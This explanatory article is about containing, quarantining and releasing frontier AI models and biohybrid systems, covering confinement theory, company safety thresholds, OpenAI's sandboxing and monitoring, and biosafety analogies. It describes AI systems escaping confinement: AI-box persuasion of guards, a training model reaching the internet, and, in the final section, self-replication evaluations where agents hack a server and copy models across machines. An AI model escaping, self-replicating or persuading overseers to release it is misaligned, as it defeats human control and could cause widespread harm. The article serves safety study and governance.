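# Containing and Quarantining Dangerous AI and Augmentation Systems, and Deciding When to Release Them

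## What it means to contain, quarantine and release a system

Containing an AI model or a living machine means keeping it and its effects behind a boundary someone has set. Companies, hospitals and governments do this when they do not know how a system would behave outside the boundary, or whether it would spread. For example, in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed its own staff's full use of a new model and paused the general release of its most advanced new models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the company's course in an essay at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called the delays costly, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported.

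Containment is any measure that stops a system from affecting or reaching anything outside a set boundary. Quarantine is holding something for a set time, or until it passes a test, because nobody yet knows whether it is dangerous. Release is any step that gives a system wider access to people, networks or the environment. This includes use by the developer's own staff, which companies call internal deployment, so Anthropic's decision was about a release. The release authority is the person or body that must consent to a release or can forbid it.

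Quarantine is only one use of containment, and many things are contained for other reasons. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, keep the world's declared stocks of smallpox virus locked up because smallpox is known to be dangerous. Doctors isolate a patient with infectious tuberculosis for the same kind of reason. In both cases, the knowledge that justifies the confinement is also enough to decide when to end it. The patient goes home when no longer infectious, and the virus remains locked up.

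A system is quarantined because people don't yet know enough about it, and there is no natural point at which they know enough. Unless someone states beforehand what would count as enough, the holder can always ask for one more test, or can release the system when continuing the quarantine becomes uncomfortable, and an outsider can't tell whether either choice is sound. With infectious disease, the rule is often a fixed period. If an illness shows itself within two weeks of exposure, a traveller who is well after two weeks can leave. A model has no known incubation period, so keeping it on a server for two weeks reveals nothing unless somebody tests it during that time. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, but Amodei presented this as a way to slow development. The wait gives people more time but does not by itself show whether the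 model is safe.

OpenAI found it difficult to set the conditions for release in advance. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained to work on long tasks, then paused access after the model failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI built new tests from those failures, and limited staff use then resumed, according to *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026). Because the new tests did not exist when the pause began, nobody could have named them then as the condition for ending it, though OpenAI could have said who would judge them.

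### Models, weights and agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its developer stores it as weights, a very large collection of numbers that training has adjusted until the model produces useful output. The weights do nothing until a computer loads them and calculates with them, but anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and recovering a stolen file does not remove any copies made from it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters partly for this reason.

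An AI agent is a model that other software runs in a loop with access to tools. The model writes a command, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. OpenAI's long-running model worked this way for extended periods and, according to the company, produced work that led to the disproof of a well-known conjecture in geometry. An agent can have physical effects without having a body. Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a future kind of AI that could operate existing laboratory equipment and robots through a computer, with perhaps millions of copies running at once.

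A microbe is contained by a physical barrier such as a wall or a filter, but AI software has at least three boundaries: which machines hold the weights, which other machines the running model can send commands to, and which people can use it. One boundary can fail while another holds. For example, a thief can take a copy of the weights while the developer's own copy stays confined, or an agent can reach someone else's server while its weights stay inside the company.

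The stages in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) show how this works in practice. In the research stage, models run in sandboxes (computing environments with restricted privileges), and frontier training has no live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work, and in external deployment it becomes available more broadly to people and organisations. OpenAI requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. It held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own standards. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same policy, staff can give a model in internal deployment access to the wider internet, the office chat system, code repositories and internal infrastructure. A model may therefore be uncontained and acting on public networks before any customer has seen it.

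### Systems with living parts

An augmentation system is a device or engineered tissue joined to a living body to restore, replace or extend a function. A biohybrid is a machine built partly from living cells or tissue. Four kinds of system come up repeatedly, and they are at very different stages of development.

Some brain implants are established medicine. Neurologists have for decades treated Parkinson's disease with deep brain stimulators, whose electrodes send small currents into the brain. Newer implants that read brain signals have let paralysed volunteers move a cursor on a screen. Gene-edited animal organs are an experimental treatment. In March 2024, surgeons in Boston transplanted a kidney from a pig with 69 genetic edits into a living man, and other patients have followed. Biohybrid robots and brain organoids wired to computers exist only in laboratories. In 2022, researchers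 at Harvard and Emory universities built a small artificial fish that swam when its human heart muscle cells contracted. In 2023, a group at Indiana University placed a brain organoid, a small clump of brain tissue grown from stem cells, on an array of electrodes and used its responses to help a computer tell speakers' voices apart.

None of these systems copies itself. Anything that spread from a pig kidney would be an animal virus that came with the organ, and a networked implant could at most pass on faulty or malicious software. A human augmentation that spread from person to person on its own is hypothetical. The living systems belong in the same discussion as AI because they pose the same decision under uncertainty. A large complication is that confining a system after an implant or transplant also means confining the patient.

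### From confined programs to boxed AI

Computer scientists worked on confining software long before AI models existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else wrote. Even if the customer has blocked all unauthorised access, the program can still do its job badly or pass the data to the program's owner. A badly done job produces wrong results as evidence, but a leak usually leaves none. Lampson's confinement problem is how to run the program so that it can send information only to the customer who called it.

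Lampson listed ways a confined program might still leak a customer's information. The program could leave a file for its owner to collect, or hide a few bits in the amount of the customer's bill. It could also vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that another program could read the pattern. Lampson called paths of this last sort covert channels, because they were not meant to carry information at all. He rejected total isolation, a rule that the confined program may call no other program, as impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. His alternative lets a confined program call another program if that program is also confined or if the customer trusts it. The operating system then has to be trustworthy, so its designers must find and block every channel. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in a system of even moderate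 complexity. For customers who could accept some leakage, he suggested the easier option of limiting how much information could get through.

Lampson pointed out that confinement is a constraint on a program while it runs, not part of the program itself. The same is true of a model. A developer can confine it one day and connect it to the internet the next without changing its weights, so saying that a model "is contained" describes the restrictions currently placed on it.

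In Lampson's note the adversary was the program's owner, but the researchers who later proposed to "box" an advanced AI worried about the program itself. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "Oracle AI", a system that can only answer questions. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed narrowing the output further, to a few multiple-choice answers, so that the machine could not persuade its guards to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had tested that weakness by playing the AI himself. He persuaded people playing the guard to let him out, although they had a financial reason to refuse. Humans played both roles, so the exercise is evidence about guards but provides little evidence about machines.

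*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) treats boxing as an engineering question. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks. Developers learn what a system can do by testing it, but a sufficiently able system might tamper with the test, copy itself elsewhere or manipulate the testers. Even tests meant to show whether the system is safe to test may be dangerous, so developers must build the container before testing begins, and it must hold against a system cleverer than they expected.

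They also argued that disconnecting the system from the network is not enough, because it could still corrupt the test records or alter the hardware it runs on. They wanted several different kinds of barriers, one behind another, with alarms between them. They thought the earlier proposals were too burdensome for a developer with competitors, so they looked for less demanding ones.

Some critics thought containment was hopeless. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had written that intelligence cannot be controlled, and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge that confinement is impractical in the long run. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) conceded much of this in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. They described containment as a tool for testing and developing an AI until it has safety properties of its own, not as a long-term solution. They also checked public vulnerability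 records and found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical flaw within the previous two years.

Nearly a decade later, OpenAI reached a similar position after a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now combines layers of sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers, and monitors what the models do. It also uses teams of its strongest models to try to break out, a job that Babcock and colleagues had suggested in 2016 giving to a human security researcher in mock exercises.

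The terminology is not fully settled. The 2017 guidelines treat boxing, containment and confinement as the same thing, but *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) distinguishes confinement from containment. Confinement covers restrictions built into the AI system, such as a metal box that blocks its radio emissions. Containment is wider and includes measures that involve the rest of the world, such as other AIs that keep the dangerous one in check. The paper defines both terms only in relation to a superintelligent AI gaining the means to dominate the world, but the distinction is also useful for much less extreme outcomes. A developer can build confinement on its own, but it needs others to carry out wider containment measures, such as companies patching their servers or a government preparing for an escape.

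Barrett and Baum included human enhancement, for instance through brain-computer interfaces, among the measures that might help people keep up with an AI and so contain it. But they also noted that enhanced humans might build a more dangerous AI.

### Contained use and deliberate release in law

European law on engineered organisms already distinguishes containment from release. The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) defines "contained use" as any activity with genetically modified micro-organisms for which the user takes specific containment measures to limit their contact with the public and the environment. *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) defines "deliberate release" as the intentional introduction of a genetically modified organism into the environment without such measures. For an engineered microbe, which rules apply therefore depends on whether specific containment measures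 are in place. An unintended release that could cause harm is called an accident and must be reported to the authorities immediately.

The contained-use directive sorts work into four risk classes and sets permission requirements by class. Work of no or negligible risk can begin once the user has notified the authorities about the premises. Low-risk work also needs its own notification. If the premises have not been notified for that class or a higher one, the user must wait 45 days unless the authority agrees to a shorter wait. Work in the two highest classes needs prior consent. A deliberate release for research needs written consent whatever the class. When there is doubt about the class, the user must apply the stricter measures until there is enough evidence for milder ones and the authority agrees. A quarantine needs this kind of rule for ending it, one that specifies both what allows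 the measures to be relaxed and who must agree.

The scheme covers some of the living systems. Animal cells in culture count as micro-organisms under the contained-use directive, so a laboratory that genetically modifies a biohybrid's cells will generally fall under it. The release directive excludes human beings from its definition of a genetically modified organism, so a patient who receives an edited organ does not become one. Part of the scheme is under revision. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) concerns new rules for putting modified micro-organisms on the market, and Inf'OGM, a specialist news site, expected that negotiations on the final text might start in early 2027.

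AI law has no equally clear line. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The framework depends on legal thresholds for the amount of computation. These thresholds identify large models, but they don't distinguish a model sealed in a research cluster from one that every employee uses. Both laws have rules that affect public release, and some that affect internal use, but neither defines a state of contained use that a developer needs an authority's consent to leave.

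Copying the biological definition would not be simple, because a model used by staff is valuable largely for its access to other systems, whereas an engineered microbe can do its work inside the vat. A legislator would have to say which connections still count as containment. Amodei has proposed a legal checkpoint before sale. According to Mathur, the plan would require companies to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or deploy it internally, and would let regulators block either step.

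## Deciding whether to confine a system, and how strictly

A developer able to make a dangerous system can release it, confine it, or choose not to build it. Confinement is attractive because the developer can still release or delete the system later, but safety then depends entirely on the confinement holding. If a single failure would be intolerable, not building the system may be the only safe option, although that also gives up any good it would have done.

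AI developers usually have to make this choice more than once. A model's abilities emerge during training, so a project that looked safe may look dangerous two months later. Most of the leading companies have therefore tried to decide in advance which abilities would make them change their plans.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a policy or law requires stronger safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that nine set capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development.

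OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve AI. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical one creates a new risk of severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would exclude many serious accidents.

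In biology, a model is High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

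OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release. It must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) traces the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each Critical Capability Level at the smallest set of abilities that would be enough. The current version, 3.1, added Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that appear earlier. Because a model may improve between full assessments, the company also sets alert thresholds meant to be crossed before a model reaches a critical level. When a model crosses an alert threshold, the company examines it more closely and makes a response plan, but the plan may be only to move the threshold if the model still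 seems far from the critical level and the risk seems acceptable.

When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google DeepMind requires protections against misuse only before external deployment. For automated AI research, it also requires protections before high-risk internal use. Development can continue without these protections in both cases, provided Google DeepMind judges that the model's weights are secure enough.

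Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since July. Its thresholds include the ability to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, to substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop new ones, and to automate AI research. Anthropic will consider the last threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

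Anthropic has changed what it commits to do when a system crosses a threshold. It originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, its policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company does not promise to carry out the industry-wide measures alone. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that stopping while other laboratories carried on could let those with the weakest protections set the pace.

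As written, OpenAI's Critical level is the most restrictive of these rules, because it can stop work on a model that nobody outside the company has used. There is a good argument for restricting models this early. An AI agent working inside a company could sabotage research or copy its own weights out, and a test just before public release comes too late to prevent either. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) makes this argument and compares AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which governments require strong security long before deployment.

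### The Astra determination

OpenAI had to act on its Critical cybersecurity threshold for the first time in August 2026, over an unreleased model called Astra. On 7 August, after several days of internal tests and expert advice, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused only those internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet a stricter set of security controls. These controls included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the weights. Activities that met them could continue, but OpenAI now monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release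 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown prompted by Astra and the Hugging Face incident in July. It had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold while researchers used smaller runs to study how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Many Astra workloads were also waiting for engineers to move them to more secure environments, with safety and alignment work going first.

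OpenAI estimated that the extra monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models themselves. If staff could not conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, and on 1 September it declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. By then the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In the same announcement, the company judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release but said it would at first limit the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, a limit also reported in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

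The framework allows a company to confirm a danger and clear a release on the same day, because the threshold determines how strong the safeguards must be, and a company that has built them may go ahead. The decision then rests on the evidence for the safeguards. In one OpenAI test, which used attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That still left about one request in twelve for other layers of protection to catch.

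It is less clear whether OpenAI obeyed its own stop rule, because the wording allows two readings. The rule required a halt until the company had specified Critical-level safeguards. By its own account, OpenAI defined its stronger security requirements over the weeks after the July incident, and some Astra work continued in August. On a strict reading, all work should have stopped first. OpenAI could answer that on 7 August it had only failed to rule out the capability, and that it let work continue only under the new controls.

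### How much doubt is enough

OpenAI restricted Astra because it could not rule out the danger, rather than waiting for tests to show that the model was dangerous. This more cautious standard brought restrictions 25 days before OpenAI confirmed its suspicion. A company that waits for proof will tend to act late because failed capability tests are inconclusive. A model that breaks into a test system has shown that it can, but a failure might be due to a poor prompt, missing tools or too little time, and a later user may do better.

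The problem with the cautious standard is that the doubt may never be resolved. In May 2025 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections, which it calls ASL-3, without having established that the model needed them. According to TuttoTech, the company explained when it rewrote its policy in 2026 that the available biological tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. The threshold was meant to be clear, but it left a wide range of uncertainty in which a model could remain indefinitely.

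Anthropic now recommends that the industry use a different test, closer to "shown to be safe". A developer should give a strong argument that its models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, so no one has to prove the danger first. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to judge.

The amount of doubt that justifies confining a system depends on how much harm would come from confining it unnecessarily and from failing to confine it when necessary. A false alarm over a minor product update does more harm than good, while a missed warning about a pathogen could lead to thousands of deaths.

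### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to confine a new model. All the figures here are invented. The delay would cost $300 million, an escape would cost $100 billion, and confinement would cut the probability of an escape by 80%. If *p* is the probability of an escape without confinement, then confinement prevents an average loss of 0.8 × *p* × $100 billion. It pays for itself when

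0.8 × *p* × $100 billion > $300 million,

which means when *p* is greater than 0.375%, or about one chance in 267.

The break-even point depends on how much confinement reduces the probability of harm. If it cut the probability by only 10%, the break-even point would rise to 3%. The reduction might be this small if a competitor were about to release a similar model with weak protections, because much the same harm would be likely anyway. Anthropic's case against pausing unilaterally rests on this point, as does Google DeepMind's practice of considering what other publicly available models can already do.

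The break-even point also depends on whose losses the developer counts. A company that expected to bear only $5 billion of the damage would break even at 7.5%, twenty times higher. A developer that counted only its own losses would therefore release many models that society would prefer it to confine.

Irreversible harm strengthens the case for confinement. If an emergency response could undo nine-tenths of the damage, the lasting loss would be $10 billion, and confinement would be worth its cost only if the probability of harm were above 3.75%. If nothing can undo the damage, the break-even point goes back down to 0.375%. Even this figure understates the case for waiting, because a developer that holds a model for a month can still release it later with better information, but information that arrives after permanent harm is too late to prevent it. For a harm such as human extinction, any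 dollar figure is arbitrary, and a large enough one would justify confining almost everything, so someone has to choose a tolerable probability directly.

Usually nobody knows *p*. One expert might put it at 0.05% and another at 5%. Confining the model wastes $260 million on average if the first expert is right, while failing to confine it costs $3.7 billion on average if the second is. A developer that simply weighs these two outcomes should confine the model if it thinks the second expert has more than about a 7% chance of being right. This is a good argument for the "cannot rule it out" standard, but only up to a point, because a developer that gives the second expert a 2% chance should, on these figures, release the model.

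The companies have not published the numbers needed for such a calculation. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve company policies. They found that no company expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm but does not say what probability of it would be acceptable.

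### Levels of strictness

Anyone who decides to confine a system must also choose how strictly. Microbiologists have a long-established scale for this. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health publish guidance that sorts laboratories into four biosafety levels, each building on the one before.

| Level | Typical microbes | What the level adds |
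|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those not known to cause disease in healthy adults | Basic training, hand-washing and safe handling; staff can work on an open bench |
| 2 | Those that cause disease but pose a moderate hazard, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access, warning signs, and ventilated cabinets for work that could create splashes or airborne droplets |
| 3 | Those that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Cabinets for all open work, two sets of self-closing doors, and air that flows inward and does not recirculate |
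| 4 | Those that often kill and have no vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | Full-body suits with their own air supply or sealed glove-box cabinets, an isolated zone or building, filtered exhaust air and decontamination of all waste |

Like the EU's contained-use directive, the guidance calls for stricter containment in doubtful cases. Staff handle a close relative of a level 4 microbe at level 4 until they have enough data to confirm that level or choose another.

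AI developers share no such scale. The nearest thing is a set of five security levels for model weights that RAND, an American research institute, published in 2024. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop, from amateurs up to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Anthropic thinks the industry will probably need something like the fourth level for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. But RAND's levels mainly concern theft of the weights rather than limits on what a running model can access.

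OpenAI's three stages deal with that access. OpenAI isolates a model most tightly at the start, when it knows least about the model, whereas a laboratory generally raises the biosafety level as the known hazard rises. OpenAI says that during research it cannot yet rely on alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend and respects their limits. It therefore depends more on sandboxes, monitoring and the ban on live internet access.

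OpenAI arrived at that last rule in steps. After the July incident, it reduced the connections that a model in training could use to reach the internet, but kept some for functions such as logging and authentication. It then had AI agents look for weaknesses, and they found vulnerabilities in almost all the remaining services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. A model in training also reached the internet in September. OpenAI now intends to keep training offline until it believes it has adequate safeguards.

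When OpenAI deploys a model internally, it removes much of the isolation and relies more on alignment, controls built into the surrounding system and real-time monitoring. The main concerns at this stage are attempts to get around security restrictions and to send sensitive data to unauthorised destinations, IT之家 reported. In external deployment, OpenAI also has to deal with malicious users. For Astra, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added automated filters, set stricter limits for accounts that looked risky and kept monitoring for unauthorised actions by the model itself.

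This order makes practical sense, but as a model gains access, its safety depends less on containment that engineers can inspect and more on alignment, which is harder to measure. The plan works only if the research stage produces good evidence about how the model will behave with access it has never had.

Outsiders can't easily tell how securely a company contains its models. Stelling and colleagues scored each company's written commitments on containment measures, by which they mean information security that prevents people from stealing a model or the model from copying itself out. Amazon scored highest, at 74%, with nearly three pages on its security, including the encryption standards it uses. Microsoft scored 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, and Meta 10%. xAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 0%.

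OpenAI lost marks because it described its security for High models in detail but not for Critical ones, a gap that became important with Astra. No company scored more than 25% for having third parties verify that its containment was good enough.

The scores rate written policies, so a company with excellent security and a short policy would score badly. They are also somewhat out of date, since Stelling and colleagues assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. Even so, a customer or regulator cannot learn from most of these policies whether a company's containment is adequate.

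### No general test for harm

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* that no program can correctly determine, for every AI, whether it would do harm. Such a program would make it much easier to decide what to confine. Their proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result about the halting problem, which showed that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.

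Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence that is able to run any program, because a perfect harm checker is impossible. If one existed, it could be used to learn whether any given program stops. For any harmless program, one could write a new program that runs the first to the end and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if the first one stops, so checking the new program for harm would show whether the first one stops. Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program.

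The proof is sound, but it covers less than the title suggests. It shows that no checker can give the right answer about every possible program, but a developer needs an answer about only one. The developer can also let the checker answer "don't know" and reject any program that gets that answer. This turns away some harmless programs but admits no harmful ones. Engineers can also restrict how they write software so that they can prove things about it. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification, and later work proved that it keeps programs isolated from one another.

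A developer may be able to verify parts of the container even when it cannot verify the model inside. Verifying a frontier model is far beyond what was done for seL4, partly because nobody has defined "harm" in a form that a computer could check. That would be a problem even if Turing's theorem were false. In practice, the theorem is mainly a reason not to wait for a universal scanner, and testing, monitoring and restricted designs remain as useful as before.

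### Choosing not to build

Mirror bacteria are the clearest current case for the third option. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Natural cells make their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, although chemists already make individual mirror-image molecules, including proteins.

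In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror cells, published a warning in the journal *Science* along with a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might largely miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and many predators would struggle to digest it. The scientists could not rule out that such an organism would spread through many ecosystems and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders not support the work, unless compelling new evidence showed it would be safe.

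A level 4 laboratory would not have resolved their concern. They considered engineered safeguards, such as making the bacterium depend on a nutrient that only a laboratory could supply, but an accident could defeat these and a malicious person could remove them. Once one group had succeeded, others could repeat the work with less care. In the calculation above, the harm could be permanent and enormous, while confinement would remove only part of the risk. The benefits of building the organism are also modest, because chemists can make mirror molecules for drugs without mirror bacteria.

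Critics have disputed both the danger and the remedy. Some doubt that a mirror bacterium would find enough food, since many natural nutrients have the wrong handedness for it. The scientists who issued the warning replied that some bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness. Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a complete mirror organism is still a distant prospect and that broad restrictions could hold back valuable research on molecules. The objection about food is a reason to lower the estimated probability of disaster, but it would reverse the recommendation only if it made that probability extremely small. Zhu's argument is stronger against a ban that extends well beyond living cells.

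The debate is therefore now about where research should stop. Some scientists would stop before anyone builds a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, because it would be a large step towards a self-sustaining cell. Others want to use mirror ribosomes to make drugs. In 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. In 2026, restraint still depends mainly on scientists declining to do the work and funders declining to fund it. Restraint is easier for them than for AI companies, because a mirror bacterium is probably at least a decade away and no company is losing customers for lack of one.

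## Judging whether a system would spread

Mirror bacteria worry biologists mainly because they might multiply. A poisonous chemical that leaks from a laboratory thins out as it travels, but a single living cell that finds food can become billions. Similarly, a faulty program that wrecks one company's servers does limited damage, but one that keeps installing itself on new machines could repeat that damage thousands of times.

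How strictly to confine a system should depend more on its chance of spreading than on the harm it could do at any one site. If the system can't spread, its holder can estimate the most harm a single failure could do and may reasonably accept a barrier that occasionally leaks. The worst case for a system that can spread depends on how many hosts exist and how quickly people respond, so even one leak may be too many.

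### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure spread with the reproduction number, R, the average number of new infections that each infection causes. For software, R is the average number of new copies, or newly affected agents, that each existing one produces before it stops working or someone removes it.

When R is below 1, each generation is on average smaller than the last, and the outbreak ends by itself. The average total number of cases, counting the first, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R), which is 2 when R = 0.5 and 10 when R = 0.9. When R is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the outbreak can grow until it runs out of hosts or someone stops it.

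Even so, many outbreaks with R above 1 die out early by chance. Suppose each copy has many independent opportunities to produce another, each with a small chance of success. The number of new copies then follows a Poisson distribution. With R = 1.5, the first copy has a 22% chance of producing none at all, and if it does produce some, those may fail in turn. Let *q* be the probability that everything descended from one copy eventually dies out. This happens only if the descendants of each of its direct copies also die out, which for Poisson numbers gives

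*q* = e^(−R(1 − *q*)).

For R = 1.5 the solution is about 0.42. The table gives results for other values, assuming unlimited hosts and no human response.

| R | Average number of cases in all | Chance that the outbreak dies out by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100% |
| 1.1 | No limit | 82% |
| 1.5 | No limit | 42% |
| 2 | No limit | 20% |
| 3 | No limit | 6% |

A single escape that died out is weak evidence that a system wouldn't spread. With R = 1.5, an escape would still die out about four times in ten, and two independent escapes would both die out about 17% of the time.

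Real spread is often more uneven than this. If half of all cases infect nobody but the average is still 1.5 new infections per case, about 77% of outbreaks die out under the negative binomial distribution, which epidemiologists commonly use to model uneven spread. A system that spreads this way could escape several times without consequence and then cause a large outbreak.

An assessor also has to measure R at the right time. In an outbreak that starts from one case, every later case has one source, so 100 cases involve 99 transmissions. The average over the whole outbreak is therefore just under 1, however fast it grew at first. The assessor should instead use the early cases, when there are still plenty of hosts. The resulting figure applies only to the setting it came from, because a program that spreads easily among unpatched machines may not spread among patched ones. R also doesn't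 measure speed. Ten generations take less than a day if each takes an hour or two, but years if each takes several months.

### A model that copies itself

A model can spread without human help only if it can obtain its weights, find a computer powerful enough to run them, gain access to that computer, install the weights and supporting software there, and keep them running. The copy must be able to do the same. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete, working replica of the model's weights, application code and the software needed to run them on other machines without human supervision.

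A model cannot normally read its own weights. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a model can copy them only by working as an agent on a computer with access to the weight file. A developer can therefore block this route by keeping the weights where the agent's commands cannot reach them.

RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations from 2025, separately tests the steps a system would need to spread: obtaining model weights and computing power, copying itself onto that computing power, and persisting there. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at getting money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them.

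These scores exaggerate the danger in one respect, because real replication requires every step to work in sequence and without anyone noticing. If four independent steps each succeed 60% of the time, all four succeed only 13% of the time. The tasks are also simpler than what a model would face outside the test.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the whole sequence in one run. They told an agent to break into a deliberately weak server and set up a working model there. An attempt counted as a success only if the installed model answered requests. Among runs in which the agent did not refuse, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6%, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%. These models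 had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, whose weights are public.

The Qwen models installed themselves, with success rates from 0% to 33%. The best result came from a fairly small model running on one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. In a separate demonstration, this model copied itself across three more machines, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first instruction.

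R depends on how many attempts each copy makes as well as how often those attempts succeed. In the laboratory chain, copies of the larger Qwen model succeeded in 9% of attempts at the second machine and 6% at the third, excluding refusals. At 6%, a copy would need about 17 attempts at equally easy targets to produce one new copy on average. The number it could make depends on how many such targets it could find and how long it would survive. Air and colleagues thought that finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs was probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test whether the agent could do this. They gave it the target's address, planted a single easy weakness and left out the defences that a real company would have.

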